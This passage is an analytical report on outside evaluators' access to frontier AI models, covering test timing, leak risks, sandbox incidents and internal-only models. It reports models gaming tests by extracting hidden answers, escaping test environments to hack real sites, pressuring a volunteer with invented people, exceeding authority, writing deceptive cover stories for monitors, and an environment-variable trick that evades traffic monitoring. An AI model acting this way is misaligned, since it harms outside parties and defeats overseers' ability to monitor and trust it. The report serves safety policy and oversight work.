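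Evaluation awareness can make short access a bigger problem, as it did with Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received a first version on 24 January and a second two days later, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered its own evaluations unreliable. Apollo expected the experiments needed to get round this to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. If it had published a low rate of deception from its usual tests, readers might have been reassured by a result that meant very little.

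Charnock and colleagues think this kind of problem is common. They say evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. AISI was more cautious in 2024, saying that how far the results of quick automated tests can substitute for those of longer expert ones was an open scientific question.

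Starting earlier gives evaluators more time, but the model they test may differ from the finished one. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* (2026) reports that AISI found the early version of Mythos Preview it first tested differed substantially in ability from the final version. Evaluators who test an early version therefore need to repeat at least a short part of their testing on the finished model.

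Companies can also separate testing from release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the four companies' internal models from 16 February to 16 March 2026, along with information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

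Deeper access doesn't make up for a lack of time. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

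### What short black-box tests have achieved

Short tests by outside evaluators have still produced findings that companies published or acted on. Anthropic's system card, for example, includes the test in which Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five research insights. Notes on the card attribute the test to METR and add that Opus 4.6 had found two of the five. According to the notes, Mythos Preview also judged ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

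Charnock and colleagues also cite accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic of evaluation results that helped improve the companies' safeguards. Black-box testing suits this work well. If an evaluator finds a prompt that gets past a filter, the company can try the same prompt, see the failure and fix it without anyone examining the model's internals. *AuditBench* provides evidence that black-box testing also works well for behaviour that a model shows openly. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator identified one of the hidden behaviours, an unusual concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 attempts.

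METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 had more mixed results. Using the model through OpenAI's servers, METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The finding was clear and useful, but the cheating ruined the measurement METR had set out to make. METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, or more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

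METR was partly reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. It said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. METR added that evaluators can't use traditional pre-release testing to tell whether a model misbehaves less or hides it better, and that they need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

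Evaluators have an interest in saying that deeper access helps, because it gives them more work and influence. The best check would be an experiment in which similar teams of outside evaluators examined the same frontier model with different depths of access and different amounts of time, but none appears to have been published. The sandbagging game came close, because the same people studied the same models with and without training access. But it covered only five models, and the team had extra hours in the second phase, which may explain some of its small improvement. *AuditBench* was much larger, but its investigator was an AI model and its targets were well behind the frontier.

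A developer could run a better experiment by planting hidden behaviours in copies of one of its own recent models and randomly assigning evaluators to different levels of access. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 35.5% and 58.0% in *AuditBench*, each of two groups would need to carry out about 76 audits. At 32 person-hours per model, the pace of the first phase of the sandbagging game, all the audits would take roughly 4,900 hours, or nearly three years' work for one person. This would be expensive, but Anthropic and Accenture could easily afford it out of what they expect to spend on evaluation.

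## How access can leak secrets or enable misuse

Deeper access is worth granting only if the value of what evaluators find exceeds the risk, which the earlier comparison wrote as q × M, the chance of abuse or a leak multiplied by the extra harm it would cause. Companies worry most about someone stealing their technology, but most of the trouble in the incidents disclosed during 2026 came from models that reached real computers while honest people were testing them.

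### Seven risks, rated by type of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) identifies seven risks of third-party access and treats weaponisation, the use of a model to do real damage, as a possible result. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, and draws on three workshops and other consultations with a total of 39 experts, some of them from frontier developers.

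They also rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. The table shows their ratings for ordinary use of a model through an API, for reading its internals and for changing them.

| Risk | What happens | API use | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model theft** | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
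| **Capability reconstruction** | Someone learns enough about how the company built the model to build a similar one | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| **Model manipulation** | Someone alters the model itself, which affects everyone who uses it afterwards | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| **Safety bypass** | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| **Accidental exposure** | Sensitive information gets out by mistake | Low | High | Medium |
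| **Credential compromise** | An attacker gets in with an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Access persistence** | Access stays open after the work has ended | Medium | Not rated | High |
| **Weaponisation** (a result) | Someone uses the model's abilities to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |

The paper's summary counts six types of access, but the full matrix has eight rows. Five of them cover a model's settings, its training data, its test results, the tools connected to it and the computers it runs on. The researchers rate access to training data as a high risk for capability reconstruction, because the data reveals much of how the model was made. They also rate access to the computers as a high risk for stolen logins and lingering access, which they consider hardest to detect and revoke with this type of access. Overall, they judge changing a model's internals to be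 the riskiest, and API use and test results the least risky.

A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without that type of access. It doesn't mean the attack is likely or would do much damage, so the ratings can't be used directly in q × M. API use rates high for safety bypass because an attacker normally has to send a model requests to get past its safeguards. How much extra harm API access could cause depends, as before, on whether the public can already use the model.

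The rating for reading internals also combines two different arrangements. An evaluator who receives a file containing the weights can lose it or pass it on, while one who studies the internals through software on the developer's servers would find it much harder to take the model. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are still hypothetical.

Google, a frontier developer with an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project, but the paper doesn't read like an argument for keeping them out. The first recommendation in RUSI's summary is that security concerns should not impede evaluations that matter for safety.

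Most of the real events that Hurel and colleagues use as illustrations did not involve evaluators. They include OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on answers from OpenAI's, and the prosecution of a former Google employee accused of stealing secrets about the company's data centres. The closest case to outside testing is the leak of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers. The whole model, including the weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta couldn't take it back. Access through an API would have given the researchers no file to share.

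### A restricted model and a contractor's login

The best-documented case of unauthorized people using an evaluator's access involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public because of its hacking skills. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a few members of a private online forum got into the model the day Anthropic announced its limited release. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group used that person's credentials and information from a data breach at another company.

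Bloomberg's source said that the group used the model regularly but avoided hacking, reportedly to avoid notice. The source also said that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Fortune (2026) notes that the group still had access two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and said it had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. In addition to the source's account, Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

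Nobody has reported any harm from this episode, but that was because of what the group chose to do. A group with worse intentions could have spent the same two weeks looking for weaknesses in other people's software.

### The dismissed OpenAI researchers

OpenAI employees allegedly passed information to an evaluator. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company suspected them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

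Two of the three, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the investigation.

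Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny wrongdoing. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that they don't believe they ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They say the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies while they worked on it. Balesni was also working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Jasmine Wang faced a different accusation, that she had read an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

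Neither side has said publicly what information METR supposedly received, so outsiders can't tell whether anything leaked. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. OpenAI instead chose METR for one of its embedded assessments in November, which suggests that it did not regard METR as a security risk. But the researchers had also warned of narrower access, and that month's pilots came with tight rules on contact with staff. They asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would protect both the company's secrets and employees whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions.

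### Tests that reached real targets

Hurel and colleagues focused on hostile people and honest mistakes, and said less about models that misbehave on their own. But the main incidents in outside testing that summer each involved both human error and unexpected model behaviour.

Several of these incidents happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for developers. Its capture-the-flag exercises were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but a faulty set-up left them connected. In one exercise, the target's made-up name happened to match a real web address. An OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise, and then used credentials it had found to operate the site. OpenAI (2026) says that the model had been told it had no internet access, and that it seemed to need only a basic weakness in the site to break in.

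Models from Anthropic and Meta also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Google later confirmed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. Willison (2026) notes that Gemini stopped each time after determining that the systems belonged to a real company. One of Anthropic's models also stopped when it found that it was in an account unrelated to the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

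Developers can easily miss such incidents. Anthropic disclosed three in July and found a fourth in August, seven months after it happened. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that finding all four required searching about 481 million transcripts.

Mythos 5's attacks on real people during the AISI evaluation had a different cause. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access to measure what a model could do with the tools available to a human attacker. It had also turned off the developers' filters for hacking requests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. These were nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol.

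In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it, and only narrowly.

AISI traced the behaviour to several faults in its own test. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve by permitted means. AISI also hadn't given the agents rules for using the internet, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. The activity began on 25 July. General security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and AISI then contained it in about an hour.

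Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the various incidents shared a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, described AISI's experiment as "good science and reasonable practice". AISI had a sound reason to connect the models to the internet, but doing so made it more important to monitor them.

AISI has since decided that its staff must justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding checks that a model can solve each task in the intended way, and monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. OpenAI promised in August to review how it handles outside testing, including requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, how to isolate tests and when to stop them. Its post announcing the review did not set out new rules.

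A developer's own tests can do the same kind of damage. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

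Much of this danger therefore comes from testing powerful models, whoever does the testing. It is an argument against outside access only where an outsider contains the models less well than the developer would, or runs a risky test that the developer would not have run. However, each additional evaluator adds another test environment that someone can set up badly. Because several developers relied on Irregular, problems at that one firm affected four developers' models.

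### How much comfort the record offers

Very few documented leaks or abuses came through evaluators. In the Mythos Preview case, people used a contractor's access without permission, and LLaMA leaked after Meta gave copies to outside researchers. The dismissed OpenAI staff deny sharing anything improperly. Testers at Irregular and AISI made mistakes but did not steal or misuse a model. None of these cases involved an evaluation organisation that set out to abuse its access.

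This record has limits as evidence. Hurel and colleagues point out that no comprehensive system exists for reporting such incidents publicly, and a competent thief would try to leave no trace. Evaluators have also rarely had the deepest kinds of access, so they have had few chances to leak what such access reveals.

Even a record with no leaks would have to be long to show that access is safe enough. Suppose evaluators had completed 100 projects with helpful-only models and none had led to a leak. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3% per project. In the earlier invented example, access to a helpful-only model was worthwhile only if the rate was below about 1.1%, and evaluators would need about 265 projects without a leak to show that. Developers can't wait for so much evidence, so they have to judge whether particular protections would stop particular kinds of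 leak.

### What protections cost the evaluator

API-only access is the strongest simple protection against theft of the weights. If someone steals a login, the company can cut them off by canceling the account, which it can't do to someone who has the weights. This protection barely limits evaluators who only want to send prompts. But those who want to study the model's internals are limited to the tools the developer has built into the API, and nobody can repeat their work after the developer retires the model.

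API access still lets someone collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it. A developer can make this harder by capping the number of requests, but a low cap leaves evaluators with too few runs to rule out rare misbehaviour. Hurel and colleagues also suggest reviewing the pattern of requests, which might reveal someone harvesting answers and wouldn't limit other users.

In a secure room on the developer's premises, evaluators can work on more sensitive material because they can't take files away. But they have to travel, get their own software approved and finish most of their analysis before they leave. A biosecurity group with four specialists might struggle to send two of them to another country for six weeks. Evaluators who work on the developer's machines may also have to reveal their methods to the developer.

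Time limits help keep access from remaining open after it is needed. Hurel and colleagues recommend logins that expire automatically and regular searches for dormant accounts. Evaluations can still be long under this approach. A developer could issue logins that expire every evening and renew them each morning for two months, so that a forgotten account would be useless by the next day. A fixed end date for the whole project hinders evaluators more, because they may need to rerun a test when the developer disputes the result.

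**Least privilege** means giving each person only the access that their task requires. The hacking specialist in the Heron example had this kind of access, so the biology filters would still have applied to a thief using that specialist's login. However, evaluators have to ask for more access before they can follow up a surprising result. A developer could limit the delay by promising to answer such requests within a day.

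Vetting can include background checks on individuals and an inspection of the evaluator's security. It can take weeks, and it is hardest on small organisations that have never needed a security department. It is better at keeping out impostors than at stopping a legitimate worker who breaks the rules. The forum member in the Mythos Preview case already worked for a contractor. A physical security key would have stopped a stranger with only a stolen password, but probably not a group that had the worker's cooperation. Monitoring for unusual use, such as work unrelated to any evaluation, would have had a better chance of stopping the group.

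Contracts can require evaluators to delete data, report breaches quickly and never train a model on the answers they collect. A company can sue an established evaluator that breaks these promises, but the threat of a lawsuit would hardly deter a spy. To protect evaluators, Hurel and colleagues suggest safe-harbour terms for good-faith research, which would stop a company from taking legal action against people for getting past the safeguards it had asked them to attack. Publishing findings can also be hazardous, so confidentiality terms can restrict what evaluators tell the public.

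### When the logs reveal the test

Logging helps a developer notice abuse and work out afterwards what happened. But a full log contains every question an evaluator asked. In the practice-machine example, the log of one successful run would show where the testers had hidden the password and what the flag was. If the developer later trained a model on that log, even by accident, the model could go straight to the flag without being any better at hacking.

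Leaked questions can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer could train it to refuse those particular questions while it still answered similar ones. The evaluator would then have to replace a set of biology questions that may have taken years to write. Questions from a government institute could also reveal what that government's intelligence agencies know about real weapons programmes.

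The usual remedy is zero data retention, which means the developer's servers process each request, return the answer and keep neither. This protects the test questions if the developer does what it promised, but an evaluator can't easily check whether the developer does so.

An agreement not to store conversations removes the evidence a developer would need after a leak. If the contractor in the Mythos Preview case had had such an agreement, Anthropic would have had no stored conversations to show what the forum group did. Anthropic instead requires 30-day retention for Mythos customers.

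Some compromises would allow some monitoring for misuse while keeping at least some of the evaluator's requests private. The developer could record when an account was active and how much it was used, but not the content of the requests. An automatic monitor could also scan requests as they arrived and store only the suspicious ones, although in a hacking evaluation nearly every request would look suspicious. Or the evaluator could keep the full log and let the developer or a neutral third party read it after an alarm.

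AISI's experience shows that leaving detection to the evaluator can work, but that the developer may find out late. AISI staff found the problem, searched all 122 runs and disclosed what they learned. But they didn't tell OpenAI about its model's part in the incident until 3 August, six days after the alarm. A developer that does without its own logs could reasonably ask to be told of such incidents within a day or two.

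### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Secure computing could, in principle, protect the model and the test questions at the same time. It relies on a sealed area inside a computer's processor, called a trusted execution environment, which even the computer's owner can't look into. Hurel and colleagues include such environments among their protections against theft and accidental exposure. An evaluation would work roughly like this:

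1. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the test.
2. Both sides agree on the software that will run the test, and the processor supplies cryptographic proof that the sealed area contains that software and nothing else.
3. Each side sends its key to the sealed area, which decrypts the model and the test and runs one on the other.
4. Only the results that both sides agreed on in advance come out.

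In a black-box test, the evaluator could receive the model's answers in full, because they would not include the weights. A white-box test is harder to arrange because software that can read the weights could also copy them into its results. The developer would therefore want to let out very little, perhaps only a score. But if the evaluator learns only that the model got 141 of 200 secret questions right, it can't tell whether the model got the other 59 wrong, refused to answer them or lost marks because a tool broke.

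Evaluators would also find it hard to improvise, since both sides would have to agree to each change to the software. They would need suitable hardware and extra engineering, and both sides would have to trust the processor's manufacturer. As with zero data retention, the developer could not watch for misuse during the test. The method therefore suits a fixed set of secret questions much better than an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour.

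### Protecting everyone else

The measures described so far mainly protect the developer and the evaluator from each other. Protecting the website that an OpenAI model broke into would have required a test environment that the model couldn't get out of. Evaluators can isolate the environment completely, but this makes it less realistic. According to Irregular's account of its incidents, reported in CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*, models need internet access for a full test of their hacking skills.

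As a compromise between a sealed environment and an open connection, an evaluator could copy useful software into the test environment in advance, or allow connections only to approved sites. AISI is building such selective controls into its hacking exercises. Someone then has to guess which tools a model will need, and a model that fails because a tool is missing will look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators who restrict internet access should therefore report the score as a lower bound on what the model could do with an open connection.

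## Which models evaluators should be allowed to test

Security precautions matter most when evaluators test models the company does not plan to sell. But employees and AI agents at frontier developers already work with such models every day, and some of the worst incidents of 2026 began during that work. The three camps therefore disagree about whether outsiders should test only models that are close to release or also the stronger ones a company keeps for itself.

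### One test on four versions

Suppose outside evaluators use the practice machine described earlier, with its hidden flag, to test each of four models from one company twenty times. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Flags found | What the score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release version, safeguards on** | 1, with 17 refusals | How much help an ordinary customer would get | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
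| **Checkpoint from two months earlier** | 8 | How far the ability had developed by then | How able the finished model is |
| **Helpful-only version** | 13 | What the finished model can do when it doesn't refuse | How the ordinary version behaves |
| **Internal-only model** | 19 | What the company's staff and agents can already do | What the public will eventually get, if anything |

The release version is the right one for judging a product, but its refusals make it a poor measure of ability. If it refuses seventeen times out of twenty, only three real attempts remain, which is too few to estimate a success rate. The helpful-only version, trained not to refuse, avoids this problem. But that training may change other behaviors too, so evaluators who want to know whether the release version would deceive its users should test the release version itself.

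Checkpoints are most useful when evaluators can test a series of them. In earlier work with OpenAI, Apollo Research showed that models could increasingly favour what the grader preferred over what users had asked for as reinforcement learning went on. A test of the finished model would show only the end of that trend. Evaluators who saw the change between two checkpoints could ask what the company had trained the model on in between. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders can. It argues that detecting scheming takes different skills from building models, and that a specialist group can apply those skills at several companies.

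"Internal-only" models range from failed experiments to tools that staff rely on. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains and tests without intending to release, but said that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

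### Reasons to withhold the strongest models

Companies add many safeguards when they prepare a model for public release, so an internal-only model may never get them. Outsiders have also had trouble containing models that some customers could already use. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. A stronger model might have done more with the same set-up mistakes. This is a good reason not to connect an internal-only model to an outsider's own test environment, but a weaker reason to stop outsiders from testing it inside the developer's environment, where staff already run it.

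Internal models also change quickly. If a company updates one every week, the results of a test lasting 20 working days will apply to a version that is about four updates old. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that developers also keep fine-tuning their internal models, adding them to new workflows and changing their tools and permissions. A copy of this environment built for remote evaluators would soon be out of date. These changes are a reason not to rely on a single long test. Short tests after each major update, with a deeper one every few months, would avoid much of the problem.

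Another worry is that outsiders would learn how far ahead the company is. A rival who heard that an internal model could do a new task would know the task was achievable, even without learning how. Anthropic is now listed on the stock market, so an evaluator might also know things about its prospects that investors don't. Companies can control much of this by restricting what evaluators publish, as OpenAI does for Transluce's results on internal-only models.

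Some developers also think that an internal model needs less protection because fewer people can use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule that its tests of unreleased models will take into account their "narrower availability" and the security around them, but faults the company for not saying how the burden of proof differs between internal and public models. The rule makes sense for misuse, because a terrorist who can't log in to a model can't ask it for help. But narrow availability does little about a model that causes harm on its own, because the company has already given that model computers, code and work to do.

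### Reasons to test them first

Apollo Research argued on 29 September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo says that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise inside a company, often long before release. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without permission, or "poison" its successor by tampering with its training. Staff used Model 2 to generate data, and any model whose output is used in training can pass on its faults, with or without deliberate tampering.

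A test at release also comes after much of the exposure to risk. Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions a week, and one session in 100,000 includes a serious unauthorised action, which makes ten a week. If staff use the model for twelve weeks before outsiders first test it, about 120 such actions will already have happened.

A test of the finished model comes too late, as Apollo argues, but an earlier test might not have prevented the attack. Evaluators who tested an early checkpoint on a standard set of puzzles, one agent at a time, might well have missed what a swarm of agents would do together. They would have had a better chance if they had also examined the systems meant to contain and monitor the agents.

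Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR, while working at Anthropic in March 2026, found a flaw in how Anthropic's software identified traffic from internal agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on, caused the software to misclassify the traffic and made it much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Querying the model through an API would not have revealed the flaw. Once evaluators know about such a flaw, they can test whether the internal model can find and exploit it.

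Earlier testing could also save the company money. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident temporarily slowed its model development and caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A developer that refuses outside tests because they take staff time should weigh that time against the money and research time it could lose in an incident.

### What METR found in four companies' internal models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is the broadest outside assessment of internal models so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. They also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, the companies' monitoring and the pace of progress. METR's summary does not name the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one about all four.

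To judge whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' capabilities using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own accounts of their agents' work. One challenge was to hack METR's infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, as it is when looking for security holes. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

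The evidence on agents' motives came partly from real incidents, including some that companies had reported to METR privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR put little weight on benchmarks of how models tend to behave or on staged demonstrations of misbehaviour.

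Opportunity depended on the companies' monitoring, and the non-public information was especially useful here. Architectural details showed that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through a long series of steps without writing them down, so a model planning something complicated would have to leave a record that a monitor could read. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained the models' reasoning to look legible.

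The monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. At Anthropic, the METR employee played a rogue model and was able to disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors didn't read the employee's notes, and METR says they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had. A real model would have had to plan the attack in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time.

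From this evidence, METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly start only a small rogue deployment and could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR said its access let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. An evaluator who had seen only public models would have had to add that the company might have a more dangerous model it had not released.

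There was still a lot that METR could not assess:

- It tested monitoring from the inside at only one company. For the others, it depended heavily on what the companies told it.
- It could not say how long its conclusion would hold, and it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.
- Its report can't tell readers which company had the most worrying models, because METR tried not to invite comparisons. Nor can readers tell whether another company joined and then left, since METR let participants withdraw silently.

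The biggest limitation may be that the conclusion held only briefly. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by November, sources were saying the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a deceptive "cover story" for their monitors. If that is right, a monitor that reads the chain of thought offers less protection than it did in March. A model may still have to write out its plans, but it could write them in a way that misleads the monitor.

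METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, covering August to October 2026, and proposes examining whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. METR now names Amazon, along with the original four, among the companies with which it has piloted such assessments.

### If the best models stay inside

More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills, writing for Axios, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the unreleased ones can be safely released. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control. Some staff think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Another debate is whether to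 keep future frontier models for internal use only.

The sources are unnamed, and employees who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues, so the article is better evidence that staff are having this debate than of how many hold each view. The gap between internal and public models is easier to confirm. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

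Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said its responsibility begins in training and includes its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

Anthropic's reply is hard to dispute after a summer in which unreleased models attacked outside systems. It also weakens the case for any access rule based on release, such as OpenAI's default. OpenAI could follow that rule and still keep outsiders from testing its best models by not releasing them. It has given evaluators more access than the rule requires, both for METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and in its November pilots, but it can stop making these exceptions at any time.

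Keeping models internal would also remove a source of evidence. METR was more confident about Opus 4.6 because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders would have no such evidence about a model used only by the company's staff. Some people Mills spoke to suggest that companies could sell products for science, mathematics and business while keeping the frontier model internal. Evaluators who tested only such a product would learn little about what the underlying model could do for the company's own agents.

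### A model that failed its own company's tests

The three positions imply different rules for withholding a model, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra helps to compare them. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its tasks. The model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

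Some people think companies should let outside reviewers test only the models they are about to release. For any other model, the company would show reviewers its test results and explain how it uses the model. California's SB 53 already requires a little of this, since frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. For GPT-6.1 Astra, reviewers would read the results that led OpenAI to shelve it, and OpenAI would say whether any staff or agents still used it. Reviewers could judge whether OpenAI had applied its standards consistently, but they would probably not discover misbehaviour that the company's tests had missed.

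If outside evaluators were entitled to test only models planned for release, they would lose that claim when a developer shelved a model for the very problems that made outside testing worthwhile. OpenAI's default for outside access covered GPT-6.1 Astra while the company planned to launch it, but stopped covering it once the company decided the model was too deceptive to sell.

Supporters of graded access would let outsiders test an internal model only after it reached an agreed trigger. UK AISI has suggested testing when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after significant changes, such as connecting it to new tools. Under a rule like this, a company would not have to offer outsiders every exploratory version. GPT-6.1 Astra's expected gains in autonomous work would probably trigger deep testing, by specialists in deception rather than biology.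 If OpenAI then stopped using the model altogether, evaluators would do better to test its replacement. But if it kept running agents on the model internally, not selling it would hardly reduce the danger those agents posed, so heavy internal use should also be a trigger.

Under near-parity, the company would have to justify withholding the model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want developers to tell evaluators their specific reasons for any refusal. A decision not to release the model would not justify refusing access, but a known flaw in the containment system might. In that case, OpenAI's own staff should also stop running the model. Evaluators could use GPT-6.1 Astra for as long as OpenAI's risk team did, and test earlier checkpoints to find out when the deception began.

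Testing a shelved model delays no launch, so D in the earlier comparison is smaller than it is for an ordinary pre-release test. M is larger, as it is for any model the public will never get, so it is more important to keep the work on OpenAI's premises.

GPT-6.1 Astra could also help evaluators check their own methods, because OpenAI already knows some of what is wrong with it. The company could give evaluators the model without sharing its findings and see whether their usual tests uncovered the model's deception. If they didn't, a clean result from the same tests on the model's replacement would be very weak evidence that the replacement wasn't deceptive.

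## How much capability information should be published

If OpenAI let evaluators test GPT-6.1 Astra, it would still have to decide who else could read their findings. An evaluator inside a company may see thousands of transcripts while the public sees only a paragraph. In the earlier comparison, publishing a secret sets q, the chance that it leaks, to 1, because attackers and rivals can read the report too. But publication can also raise p, because lawmakers can act on published findings and other scientists can catch the evaluator's mistakes.

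### Three reasons for secrecy

Some findings would help an attacker, such as a prompt that gets past a model's biology filters. All three camps accept this as a reason to withhold the prompt. The reason often stops applying once the company has fixed the filter, because the prompt is then much less useful to an attacker, although it may still work on other companies' models.

Other findings would help a rival. For example, a description of a new training method could save a competitor months of research. Companies defend withholding such details on commercial grounds, because they paid for the research, and on safety grounds, because a faster race leaves everyone less time to make models safe. Outsiders can't easily tell which concern led to a decision, since both are reasons to withhold the same information.

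A company may also withhold a finding because it is embarrassing. No camp defends secrecy for this reason, but a company can claim one of the better reasons instead. One check is to ask whether it would have cut the same passage if the result had been flattering. A company would fail this check if it published its filters' error rate when the rate was low but called it confidential when the rate was high.

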